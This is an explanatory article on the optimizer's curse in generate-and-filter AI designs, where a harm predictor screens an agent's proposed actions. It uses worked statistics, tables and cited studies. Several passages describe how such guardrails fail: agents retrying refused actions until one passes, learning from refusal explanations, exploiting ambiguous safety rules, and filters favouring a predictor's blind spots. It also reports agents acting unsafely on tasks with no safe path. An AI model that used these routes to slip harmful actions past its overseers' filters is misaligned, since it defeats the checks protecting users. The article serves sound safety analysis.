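# The optimizer's curse when an AI's candidate actions are filtered by a harm predictor

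## What is a generate-and-filter design, and what is the optimizer's curse?

In a generate-and-filter design, one component of an AI system suggests actions and another estimates how likely each action is to cause harm. The system carries out an action only if the estimate is low enough. AI safety researchers have proposed such designs as a way to get useful work from an AI agent they do not fully trust.

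The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The idea comes from decision analysis, which helps organisations compare options under uncertainty. It applies to generate-and-filter designs because the filter picks actions using estimates that contain errors. The more actions the generator suggests, the more chances those errors have to affect which one is picked.

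### The design step by step

For a given task, the proposer suggests N candidate actions, but it cannot execute any of them without approval. A separate model, the harm predictor, estimates the probability that each candidate would cause a specified harm, such as the loss of a customer's data. The designer sets a threshold, and the system blocks every candidate whose estimated probability is above it. If several candidates survive, a selection rule picks the one to execute. If none survives, the system abstains.

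The selection rule can take three forms. The system can execute any candidate that passes the filter, such as the first one it finds. It can execute the candidate that the predictor rates safest. Or it can execute the most useful candidate that passes, as measured by a separate score. The number of candidates affects risk differently under each rule.

An agent can also propose candidates one at a time. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, describes a guardrail that receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and one proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When the guardrail blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar loop for agents that call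 software tools. After a warning, the agent may refuse the task or revise its action, and the guardrail checks the revision again. In such a loop, N is the number of attempts, and the selection rule is to accept any action that passes. The attempts are not independent, because the agent has received an explanation of why the last one failed.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a model that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, and is designed to have no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that filters another AI's proposed actions. The guardrail first generates the plausible readings of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous. It then estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of those readings, and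 rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

In this proposal, the system may respond to a rejection by handing over to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, or by deferring to a human. Where some readings of a rule suggest harm, the guardrail can also point towards the safest option, which is a step from a plain filter to choosing the action with the lowest estimated harm. The guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer agent could find its way around it.

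Proponents of the Scientist AI want to keep the predictor separate from the agent because they think an AI needs three things to pose the dangers they worry about: intelligence, affordances (the means to change things in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that removing one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but gives up goal-directedness, and its affordances are small because it only outputs probabilities. A predictor with goals could skew its harm estimates in favour of the outcomes it preferred, and the proponents think that current training methods, which reward models for results or have them imitate people, may well produce such goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He co-leads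 LawZero, a nonprofit set up to develop the idea. Its immediate aim, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that attaches to existing models.

This separation addresses a predictor with a motive to mislead, but not one that is honestly wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the proposal. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A second threshold covers the whole deployment, since many individually acceptable releases can add up to a large effect.

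The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it concerns only harms that require many errors in a coordinated pattern. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, as does its public announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). That limit is reasonable, but it means the theorem doesn't cover the optimizer's curse, which needs only honest mistakes and a choice among the estimates that contain them.

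### Misses, false alarms and calibration

Buying a used car has the same structure. Suppose a buyer finds 100 cars, 10 of which have a serious hidden fault. A mechanic inspects each car, estimates the probability of a fault, and rejects every car above 20%. He lets through 2 of the 10 faulty cars, a miss rate of 20%, and rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. That leaves 83 cars, of which 2 are faulty, so a buyer who picks one at random has a 2.4% chance of getting a faulty car.

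This last figure is the residual risk, which for an AI system is the probability that the action it executes is harmful. It depends on the share of faulty cars as well as on the mechanic's error rates. If 50 of the 100 cars had been faulty and his error rates had stayed the same, 10 faulty and 45 sound cars would have passed, and the residual risk would have been 18%. It also depends on how the buyer chooses, for example whether she takes the first car that passes, the one with the lowest fault probability, or the cheapest one on the approved list.

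A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. A guard can bring both to zero for some policies, but not for all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string, such a guard is possible exactly when some algorithm can tell whether any given output breaks the rules. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard with no misses has to block infinitely many permissible outputs. The proof does not show how often errors occur in practice, and a filter with a low miss rate may still be very useful.

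Calibration is a separate property. The mechanic is calibrated if his probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the cars he gives a 10% chance of a fault actually has one. A claim that he is calibrated must specify the set of cases, because he could be right on average over all 100 cars while underestimating the chance of a fault in diesels and overestimating it in petrol cars. If he does not know the signs of flood damage and confidently passes every flooded car, he has a blind spot. In an AI filter, a blind spot is a class of harmful actions to which the predictor confidently gives low harm estimates.

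A buyer who wanted to know how far to trust the mechanic might keep records only on the cars she and her friends bought. Those records would measure his calibration after selection, which can be worse than his calibration over all the cars he inspected.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out how large it can be. They showed that when an analyst estimates the value of several options, each with some error, and recommends the one with the highest estimate, the decision maker should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate.

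Their simplest example has three options, all worth zero. The analyst's estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the analyst repeated the study many times, the estimates for each option would average to its true value. But the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is above zero unless all three are below zero, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the decision maker expects about 0.85 on average but gets an option worth zero.

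The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If that standard deviation is $10 million, choosing among three equally good options gives an expected disappointment of $8.5 million. The disappointment also grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

It may seem odd that unbiased estimates allow this. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two lines. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let *i* be the option with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

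V(*i*) − μ(*i*) ≥ V(*i*) − μ(*b*) ≥ V(*b*) − μ(*b*).

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than *b*, and the right one because no estimate is higher than that of *i*. The last term averages zero, because *b* is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be and its estimate is unbiased. So the first term, the disappointment, averages zero or more. Unbiasedness guarantees an average error of zero for an option that could be named before seeing any estimates, but not for *i*, which is selected partly because of its own error.

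Three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates of their values would be identical. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as the spacing Δ grows. The figures they printed for this were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the problem.

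| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a spacing of 1.0, which equals the standard deviation of the errors, the analyst picks the best option almost three times in four and still overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The authors attribute the mistake in the original figures to their simulation model and give no detail. A quick calculation that compares the highest estimate with the value of the truly best option comes close to the mistaken figures. The estimate should be compared with the value of the option the analyst chose, which is sometimes a worse one. The mistaken figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes,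 and they make the curse look much easier to escape than it is.

The optimizer's curse also depends on how the estimates' errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler take two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option usually looks too good. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Selection adds bias only when the errors differ. In a harm predictor's blind spot, however, the shared error always points the same way, so the estimates are biased even before selection.

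*The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate may well be the best decision available, and that the mistake is taking that estimate at face value. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them.

### The winner's curse and Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse resembles the better-known winner's curse in auctions. Several bidders compete for one object that is worth about the same to all of them, such as the oil under a tract of seabed, and each estimates its value privately. The highest bid tends to come from the most optimistic bidder, who overpays unless he has lowered his bid to allow for this. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the problem in 1971. The mathematics is similar because in both cases someone acts on the most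 extreme of several noisy estimates. But an auction has many bidders estimating the value of one object, and each must consider how the others will behave, whereas the optimizer's curse needs only one decision maker with several options and no rivals.

Goodhart's law is a broader and looser idea than the optimizer's curse: a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target for selection. Bengio and colleagues appeal to it in 2025 when they warn that a capable AI could turn a small ambiguity in its safety instructions into a disastrous outcome. Such an ambiguity is a standing flaw in the measure that an agent can search for. The optimizer's curse requires no flaw in the measure beyond random noise, and it can occur even when nobody responds to the measure. Goodhart's law therefore applies to a proposer that learns from rejections which descriptions of an action get past the filter,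 while the optimizer's curse can affect even a proposer that draws its candidates blindly.

### From value to harm

The signs reverse for a harm filter, where the attractive candidate is the one with the lowest estimated harm. The error that matters is an underestimate, which can let a harmful action through, while an overestimate denies the user a harmless one.

Suppose several candidates each have a true 5% chance of causing harm, and the predictor's errors are independent, normal and unbiased on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of one. (Errors in probabilities cannot be normal, because probabilities are bounded by zero and one.) The lowest of three estimates is on average 0.85 below the true log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.2%. The lowest of ten is on average 1.54 below, or about 1.1%. An estimate of 1.1% would pass a 2% threshold, although accurate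 estimates would have blocked all ten candidates.

The chosen action in this example is no more dangerous than the others, and its chance of harm is 5% both before and after the search. The search produced an estimate low enough that the system executed the action when it should have abstained. Smith and Winkler's analyst has to recommend something and mostly needs the ranking to be right, but a filter compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, so the level of the estimate matters as well.

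Applying a threshold is a form of selection, even with a single candidate. Suppose the predictor could score the same action many times with fresh errors. The system would execute the action only when the estimate fell below the threshold, and in those cases the true harm would exceed the estimate on average. Some of the curse is therefore present at N = 1, and how much it grows with more candidates depends on the selection rule.

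## Does risk grow with the number of candidates if the actor takes any action that passes?

On most tasks, risk does not grow with the number of candidates. If the system executes a random candidate from those that pass the filter, the chance that it is harmful is the same with two candidates as with two thousand. The exception is a task with no safe solution, where each extra candidate gives the harm predictor another chance to pass a harmful action by mistake, and the system acts only if that happens. As the number of candidates grows, such tasks can account for most of the risk even if they are rare.

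### The harmful share of passing candidates

Suppose that 5% of the proposer's candidates are harmful, and that the harm predictor misses 2% of the harmful ones and blocks 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 5,000 are harmful, and 100 of these pass. The other 95,000 are harmless, and 85,500 of these pass. So 100 of the 85,600 passing candidates are harmful, which means the filter has cut the risk from 5% to about 0.12%.

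Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write h for the share of candidates that are harmful, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

harmful share of passing candidates = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)).

The number of candidates, N, does not appear. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the equivalent result for language models that generate many answers and submit a random one from those that a checker accepts. Picking a random passing candidate is the same as shuffling the candidates and taking the first one that passes. If the candidates are independent of each other given the task, the rejections that came before carry no information about the one that passes. Iyengar's formula is about correct answers, but the same derivation works for harmful actions:

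chance of executing a harmful action = harmful share × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the chance that a single candidate passes, here 85.6%. The bracket is the chance that at least one candidate passes.

That second factor does depend on N. With one candidate, the system abstains on 14% of tasks and executes a harmful action on 0.10% of them. With many candidates, it almost never abstains and executes a harmful action on 0.12% of tasks. The rise is larger if the filter is overcautious. With a false-alarm rate of 90% and the same miss rate, the system would execute a harmful action on 0.1% of tasks with one candidate and on about 1% with a hundred. But with a hundred it would also complete far more tasks, and about 1% of the actions it executed would be harmful in both cases.

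If the actor picks at random among the candidates that pass, the optimizer's curse stays at its N = 1 level, because the draw uses no information about the candidates except that they passed. A larger pool does contain more errors: among 1,000 candidates, one harmful candidate passes on average, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. But about 855 harmless candidates also pass, and the draw is no more likely to pick the harmful one than any other. Every harmful action the system executes is an error by the predictor, but adding candidates does not make these errors a larger share of the actions it executes. The risk can grow with the number of candidates if the actor instead picks the most useful one that passes.

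### Tasks with no safe solution

Now suppose a user asks an agent to free 500 gigabytes on a server, and the only files large enough to delete are the company's sole backups. Every action that achieves the goal is harmful. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, defines a task as having no safe path if no action would both fulfil the request and avoid the specified risk.

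If the agent keeps proposing ways to delete the backups until one passes, and the predictor errs independently each time, then

chance of executing a harmful action = 1 − (1 − m)^N.

If every candidate is harmful and the predictor misses 2% of harmful actions, the chance that the system takes a harmful action is 2% with one attempt, 18% with 10 and 87% with 100. After 35 attempts, a harmful action is more likely than not. The user is protected only if the system abstains, and every retry makes that less likely. The guardrail in *OSGuard* considers at most three proposals in any one state, which would limit the chance of a harmful action there to 5.9%.

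The formula assumes that the agent never gives up on the request, but real agents often do. Shang and colleagues gave 20 models a partly completed task and asked for the next action. When no safe path existed, the frontier models acted unsafely on 27–40% of the items, compared with 5–7% when a safe path existed, and their most common response was to propose an alternative. Open-weight models acted unsafely on 58–83% of the items with no safe path. Suppose the system would accept an alternative, such as asking the user to buy more storage, as finishing the task. If 40% of an agent's proposals were harmful and the filter had the error rates above, about 1.5% of the passing actions would be harmful, however many attempts the agent had. The risk grows towards certainty only if the system accepts nothing except the result the user asked for. The models in this study had no filter, though, and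 an agent that has just had a reasonable alternative rejected might behave worse.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured what retries do in practice. Their agents worked in a sandboxed command line, where harm meant executing a command that broke a stated policy. Without a filter, harm occurred in 34.5% of episodes. They then tested two filters that refused any command with a risk score above a threshold and let the agent try again:

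| Filter | Harm if the first refusal ended the episode (estimate) | Harm when the agent could continue (live runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Stricter threshold | 10.0% | 16.5% |

When the agent was allowed to continue after a refusal, the looser filter lost more than two fifths of its benefit and the stricter one lost about a quarter. Not all of this loss comes from retrying the refused command, because an agent that continues also has more steps in which to do something else harmful. The agents were not trying to evade the filter, and all ran on one family of fairly small open-weight models. Still, the experiment shows that a designer who counts each refusal as a harm prevented will overestimate the filter's benefit.

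### A mix of tasks

A deployed system handles both kinds of task and usually can't tell them apart in advance. The table shows the residual risk (the harmful share of the actions the system executes) for three ways of spreading the same harmful candidates across tasks. In every row, 5% of all candidates are harmful, the miss rate is 2% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

| Where the harmful candidates occur | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
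|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, at 5% on every task | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| On 1% of tasks every candidate is harmful; on the rest, 4% are | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.96% |
| On 5% of tasks every candidate is harmful; on the rest, none are | 0.12% | 0.95% | 4.4% |

With one candidate per task, the residual risk is 0.12% in every row, so a designer who tested the filter that way could not tell from the result what the risk would be at N = 100. When all the harm is in 5% of the tasks, the residual risk approaches 5% as N grows, which is the same as the risk with no filter.

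So to predict the risk, the designer needs to know the harmful share of candidates, the predictor's error rates, and how often the proposer gets a task on which nearly everything it can suggest is harmful.

### Shared and independent errors

The retry formula treats the predictor's judgements of different candidates as independent. They often aren't, because the candidates for one task resemble each other. If the predictor detects that the files are the only backups, it will probably block every command that deletes them. If it doesn't, it will probably pass the first such command.

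In the extreme case, the predictor makes one judgement per task and applies it to every candidate. If it is wrong on 2% of the tasks with no safe solution, the system executes a harmful action on 2% of them, whether the agent makes one attempt or 100. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the predictor blocks every candidate on 90% of these tasks, and on the other 10% it misses each candidate independently with probability 20%. The average miss rate is still 2%.

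| Errors on tasks with no safe solution | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each candidate | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Partly shared | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Fully shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When the predictor's errors are shared across a task's candidates, retries are less dangerous but the first attempt is just as dangerous, so sharing doesn't protect against a blind spot. Sharing makes little difference on ordinary tasks, where 5% of the candidates are harmful. A predictor that missed every harmful candidate on 2% of tasks and none on the others would leave a residual risk of about 0.11%, compared with 0.12% if its errors were independent.

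If the agent deliberately varies its approach, its attempts may probe different weaknesses, and the chance that one gets through can be somewhat higher than the retry formula gives, because that formula assumes independent errors. However the errors are related, that chance can't exceed N times the average miss rate. But the miss rate can rise during the search if the agent learns from the explanations that come with each refusal.

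Data on software checkers fits the partly shared case best. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs that language models had written for programming-contest problems, using each problem's public tests as the filter and its full set of tests as the truth. The public tests passed no wrong programs on most problems, but passed many on a few. Iyengar also used a small sample of attempts to predict the success rate when a language model judged repairs to real software. The error of those predictions fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.7 when each issue had its own error rates instead of one average.

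Iyengar's formulas still assume that the candidates are independent within a task. The paper warns that near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias its predictions, especially when N is large.

### Resampling code until the tests pass

An early experiment on retries concerned wrong code rather than harmful actions. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed the tests. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task's original tests served as the filter, and a much larger set of hidden tests checked whether the programs that passed were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and at least 50 for each MBPP task, from models including Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Cohere's Command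 models and GPT-4o.

Retrying can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models, and for several of them it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of retries. The wrong programs that passed were concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

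Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a set penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave zero if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

It may seem odd that the useful number of attempts is finite even when attempts are free, since each attempt is a fresh draw from the same model. The reason is that the tasks change. The model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The paper includes a simple model of this, with values measured for the smallest Llama 3.1 model:

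- 58% of tasks are easy, and the model's programs for them are correct 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and its programs for them are correct 13% of the time.
- The tests pass every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones.

With these values, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, even though the tests are no worse. It levels off at 63%, the rate for hard tasks alone.

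If a wrong program loses C points, another attempt is worthwhile only while the wrong share is below 1/(1 + C). In this example, that means two attempts if the penalty is one point, one if it is four, and none if it is eight. If the penalty is less than about 0.6 points, more attempts always help. The limit exists because the wrong share rises with more attempts, so it does not apply to the evenly spread case above, where the system executes 855 harmless actions for every harmful one at any N. In that case, if the first attempt is worth the risk, every later attempt is too.

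Two things limit how far this result carries over to harm filters. First, the original tests never rejected a correct program, while a harm filter rejects some harmless actions. Second, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for some models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Those families could therefore use many more attempts when a wrong program carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

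### Later work on imperfect checkers

Later studies support the idea of a ceiling on what retries can achieve, but they show that the ceiling can change. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a language model becomes a better checker when it gives finer-grained scores, evaluates each candidate several times and judges each criterion separately. A better checker here means one with a lower miss rate, a lower false-alarm rate, or both.

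Repeated checks help only if their errors differ. Iyengar took the majority verdict of nine calls to a pool of eight language-model judges and compared it with a single call. On graduate-level science questions, the majority verdict accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers. On mathematics problems, it accepted slightly more, 53% instead of 51%, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

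Iyengar also found that the original HumanEval tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises. Both can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, and the ones it does write are closer to being right.

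For a harm filter, Iyengar's quantity corresponds to the miss rate, so a designer who measures a miss rate of 2% with one proposer can't assume it will hold for a more capable one. Checkers that give a score may be easier to correct than fixed tests. Iyengar adjusted the thresholds of 19 reward models, which score the quality of answers, so that each generator's correct answers passed equally often. The stronger generator's wrong answers were then no longer more likely to pass. That result comes from mathematics problems and two models of the same family, so a designer would still need to measure the miss rate again after changing the proposer.

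## What happens when the actor takes the action rated safest?

As the number of candidates grows, the chosen action usually becomes safer, but the predictor underestimates its harm by more. This holds if very large errors are rare enough and the predictor's errors do not depend on how harmful an action really is. If either condition fails, true safety can stop improving or get worse. If the predictor underestimates one kind of harmful action badly enough, that kind can become the most likely choice even if it makes up only one in a thousand candidates.

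### The normal model

Suppose the candidates' true harm, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed with variance T. The predictor's estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance S. The actor takes whichever of the N candidates has the lowest estimate.

Let m(N) be the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the average gap between the largest and smallest draws, which is twice m(N). The gap is 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100, so m(10) is about 1.54 and m(100) is about 2.51. For 1,000 draws, m(N) is about 3.24.

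The estimates have variance S + T, so the lowest one is on average √(S+T) × m(N) below the mean. Part of that distance is real and part is error, and in a normal model the two parts are in the ratio T to S. So, on average,

reduction in the chosen action's true harm = T/√(S+T) × m(N)

underestimate of its harm = S/√(S+T) × m(N).

If S and T both equal one, the two quantities are the same. The table applies this to candidates whose average log-odds correspond to a 5% chance of harm.

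| N | Reduction in true harm, and underestimate (log-odds) | Estimated chance of harm | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The true chance of harm falls as N grows, but the estimate falls faster. The true chance is about three times the estimate at N = 10 and about ten times at N = 1,000. The percentages are converted from average log-odds. The residual risk is an average of probabilities, which gives more weight to riskier cases, so it is somewhat higher, at about 7% for N = 1, 2.4% for N = 10 and 0.7% for N = 1,000.

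A more accurate predictor makes the chosen action safer and reduces the underestimate of its harm. With T = 1 and 100 candidates, an error variance of 0.25 makes the chosen action 2.24 units safer than average, and its harm is underestimated by 0.56. With an error variance of 4, the action is only 1.12 units safer and the underestimate is 4.49. If T is zero, as in Smith and Winkler's example of three equal options, the chosen action is no safer than average, and the whole gap between its predicted harm and the average is error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer of their paper, puts the disappointment for 30 equal options at about twice the standard deviation of the errors.

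The model also assumes that the predictor is equally uncertain about every candidate. A reader's comment on the same explainer gives an example of unequal uncertainty. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of their contents. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are noisy and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins, five fewer than in the accurately labeled box. Similarly, an actor that picks the action with the lowest harm estimate will tend to pick actions whose harm the predictor estimates poorly. If those actions are also more dangerous than average, having more candidates can make the choice worse.

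### What large errors do to the choice

The steady improvement in the table depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. To see why, suppose the predictor gives each candidate a safety score equal to its true safety plus an independent error. Suppose also that 95% of candidates are harmless, with a true safety of 2, and 5% are harmful, with a true safety of 0. The actor takes the candidate with the highest score.

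The next table gives the chance that the chosen action is harmful for three kinds of error. All three are symmetric and have a standard deviation of one, so they differ only in how quickly large errors become rare. An error of more than 5 in the safe direction occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates if errors are normal, once in 2,400 if their tails are exponential, and once in 432 if they follow the power law used here. (Under that law, the chance of an error larger than x in either direction is 1/(1 + x)³.)

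| N | Normal errors | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0004% | 0.3% | 3.4% |

With normal errors, the risk keeps falling as the number of candidates, N, grows. With exponential tails, it stops falling almost at once. With power-law tails, it is lowest, at about 0.3%, with a handful of candidates, then climbs back towards 5%, the risk from picking a candidate at random, as N grows.

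A very high score requires a large error whether the candidate is harmless or harmful. To score 10, a harmless candidate needs an error of 8 and a harmful one needs an error of 10. If errors are normal, an error above 10 is about 80 million times rarer than one above 8, so a candidate with that score is almost certainly harmless. With exponential tails, it is 17 times rarer, and the ratio stays at 17 for higher scores. Under the power law, it is only 1.8 times rarer, and the ratio approaches one as scores rise, so a sufficiently high score gives almost no information about whether the candidate is harmful.

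### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Their main subject was the training of language models against the scores of a reward model, but they also studied selection by a threshold. They write the score as U = X + V, where V is the true value and X is the error. Here V stands for true safety. The theorem makes four assumptions:

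- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is extremely large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Log-normal and power-law distributions have this property.
- Large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large values of X. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

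Under these assumptions,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If the actor accepts only candidates that score at least t, and keeps raising t, the average true safety of those candidates returns to the average of the whole pool. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof divides the candidates that score above t by their true safety, V. Those with ordinary values of V need an error, X, of roughly t. For very large t, the tail of X is so flat that an error above t − 1 is hardly more likely than one above t, so these candidates pass at nearly the same rate whatever their true safety. Candidates with very high V can also pass, but they are too rare to affect the average. Candidates that combine a fairly large V with a fairly large error are also too rare, because both are unlikely.

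The threshold theorem also applies when the actor picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. Given the second-highest score, the winner is a random draw from the distribution of candidates that score above it. The second-highest score therefore acts as the threshold t, and it rises as N grows.

A companion theorem covers the favourable case, in which errors are independent of V, their tail falls faster than any exponential (as a normal tail does), and V has no upper limit. The average V among accepted candidates then grows without limit as t rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

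The theorem grew out of a 2023 post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which explains why moderate selection can still help. In one of its examples, the density of the error X falls like exp(−2√x) and that of V like exp(−v^0.8). Below about 10, a large V is roughly as likely as a large X, so selection raises both. Far above 10, a large X is much more likely. As selection strengthens, the average of V therefore rises at first, then falls back to where it started.

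For a harm filter, a return to the average means that the predictor's ranking no longer helps, even though the chosen action's estimated harm is extremely low. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls such a return catastrophic, and a reader objected in the comments that the word was too strong. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that a random action by a very capable system might itself be a disaster.

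If errors are independent of true value, selecting actions with high scores can't bring their average true value below the average for all actions. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to the post, gives a short proof. An action's score is X + V, where X is the error and V is the true value, and the selected actions are those with X + V ≥ t. When the error is fixed at any value x, this condition becomes V ≥ t − x, and restricting V to its higher values can't lower its average. Since this is true for every x, it is true overall.

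### When errors depend on true harm

The assumption that errors are independent is a strong one. A reader's review of the 2023 post argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure works in the ordinary cases they chose it for and fails elsewhere. An expert may judge most research proposals well but fail completely on one that contains clever manipulation, and that failure does not resemble random noise. Responding to an objection about the word "catastrophic", the authors acknowledged that failures outside the ordinary range are probably more important overall, but said they had wanted to show that bad outcomes are possible even when errors are independent.

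If the error depends on true safety, V, light tails don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Every estimate is unbiased and no error distribution has a heavy tail. But the predictor scores the safest candidates exactly and overrates some mediocre ones so much that they dominate at extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the average V then tends to zero, which appears to be a slip. Candidates with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given extreme score, so they come to dominate and the limit is 1. Either way, true safety stops improving. If the error had variance 4 for every candidate, the average V would grow without limit. Measuring the safest candidates more accurately therefore makes the outcome worse, because errors can no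 longer raise their scores.

The follow-up post also describes a case in which selection does worse than a random choice, even though the evaluator is unbiased. The worst candidates have the widest errors, and half of those errors raise the score, so many of the highest scores belong to the worst candidates. A harm predictor could behave like this if the most dangerous plans are also the hardest to assess.

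### A blind spot

Now suppose that the predictor has a blind spot: 0.1% of the candidates are harmful, and it gives all of them lower harm estimates than any harmless candidate. The actor then takes a harmful action whenever the pool contains at least one, so

chance of executing a harmful action = 1 − 0.999^N.

If harmful candidates get the same range of estimates as harmless ones, the predictor still can't detect them, but the actor is no more likely to pick a given harmful candidate than a harmless one. The middle row shows an intermediate case, in which both groups' estimates are normally distributed and the harmful candidates' estimates average one standard deviation lower.

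| Estimates for the harmful 0.1% | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same range as harmless candidates | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lower than every harmless candidate | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the actor chose at random among the candidates that pass, even the blind spot in the bottom row would lead to a harmful action only about 0.1% of the time, whatever the value of N. Taking the candidate with the lowest harm estimate instead raises that risk to 63% at N = 1,000.

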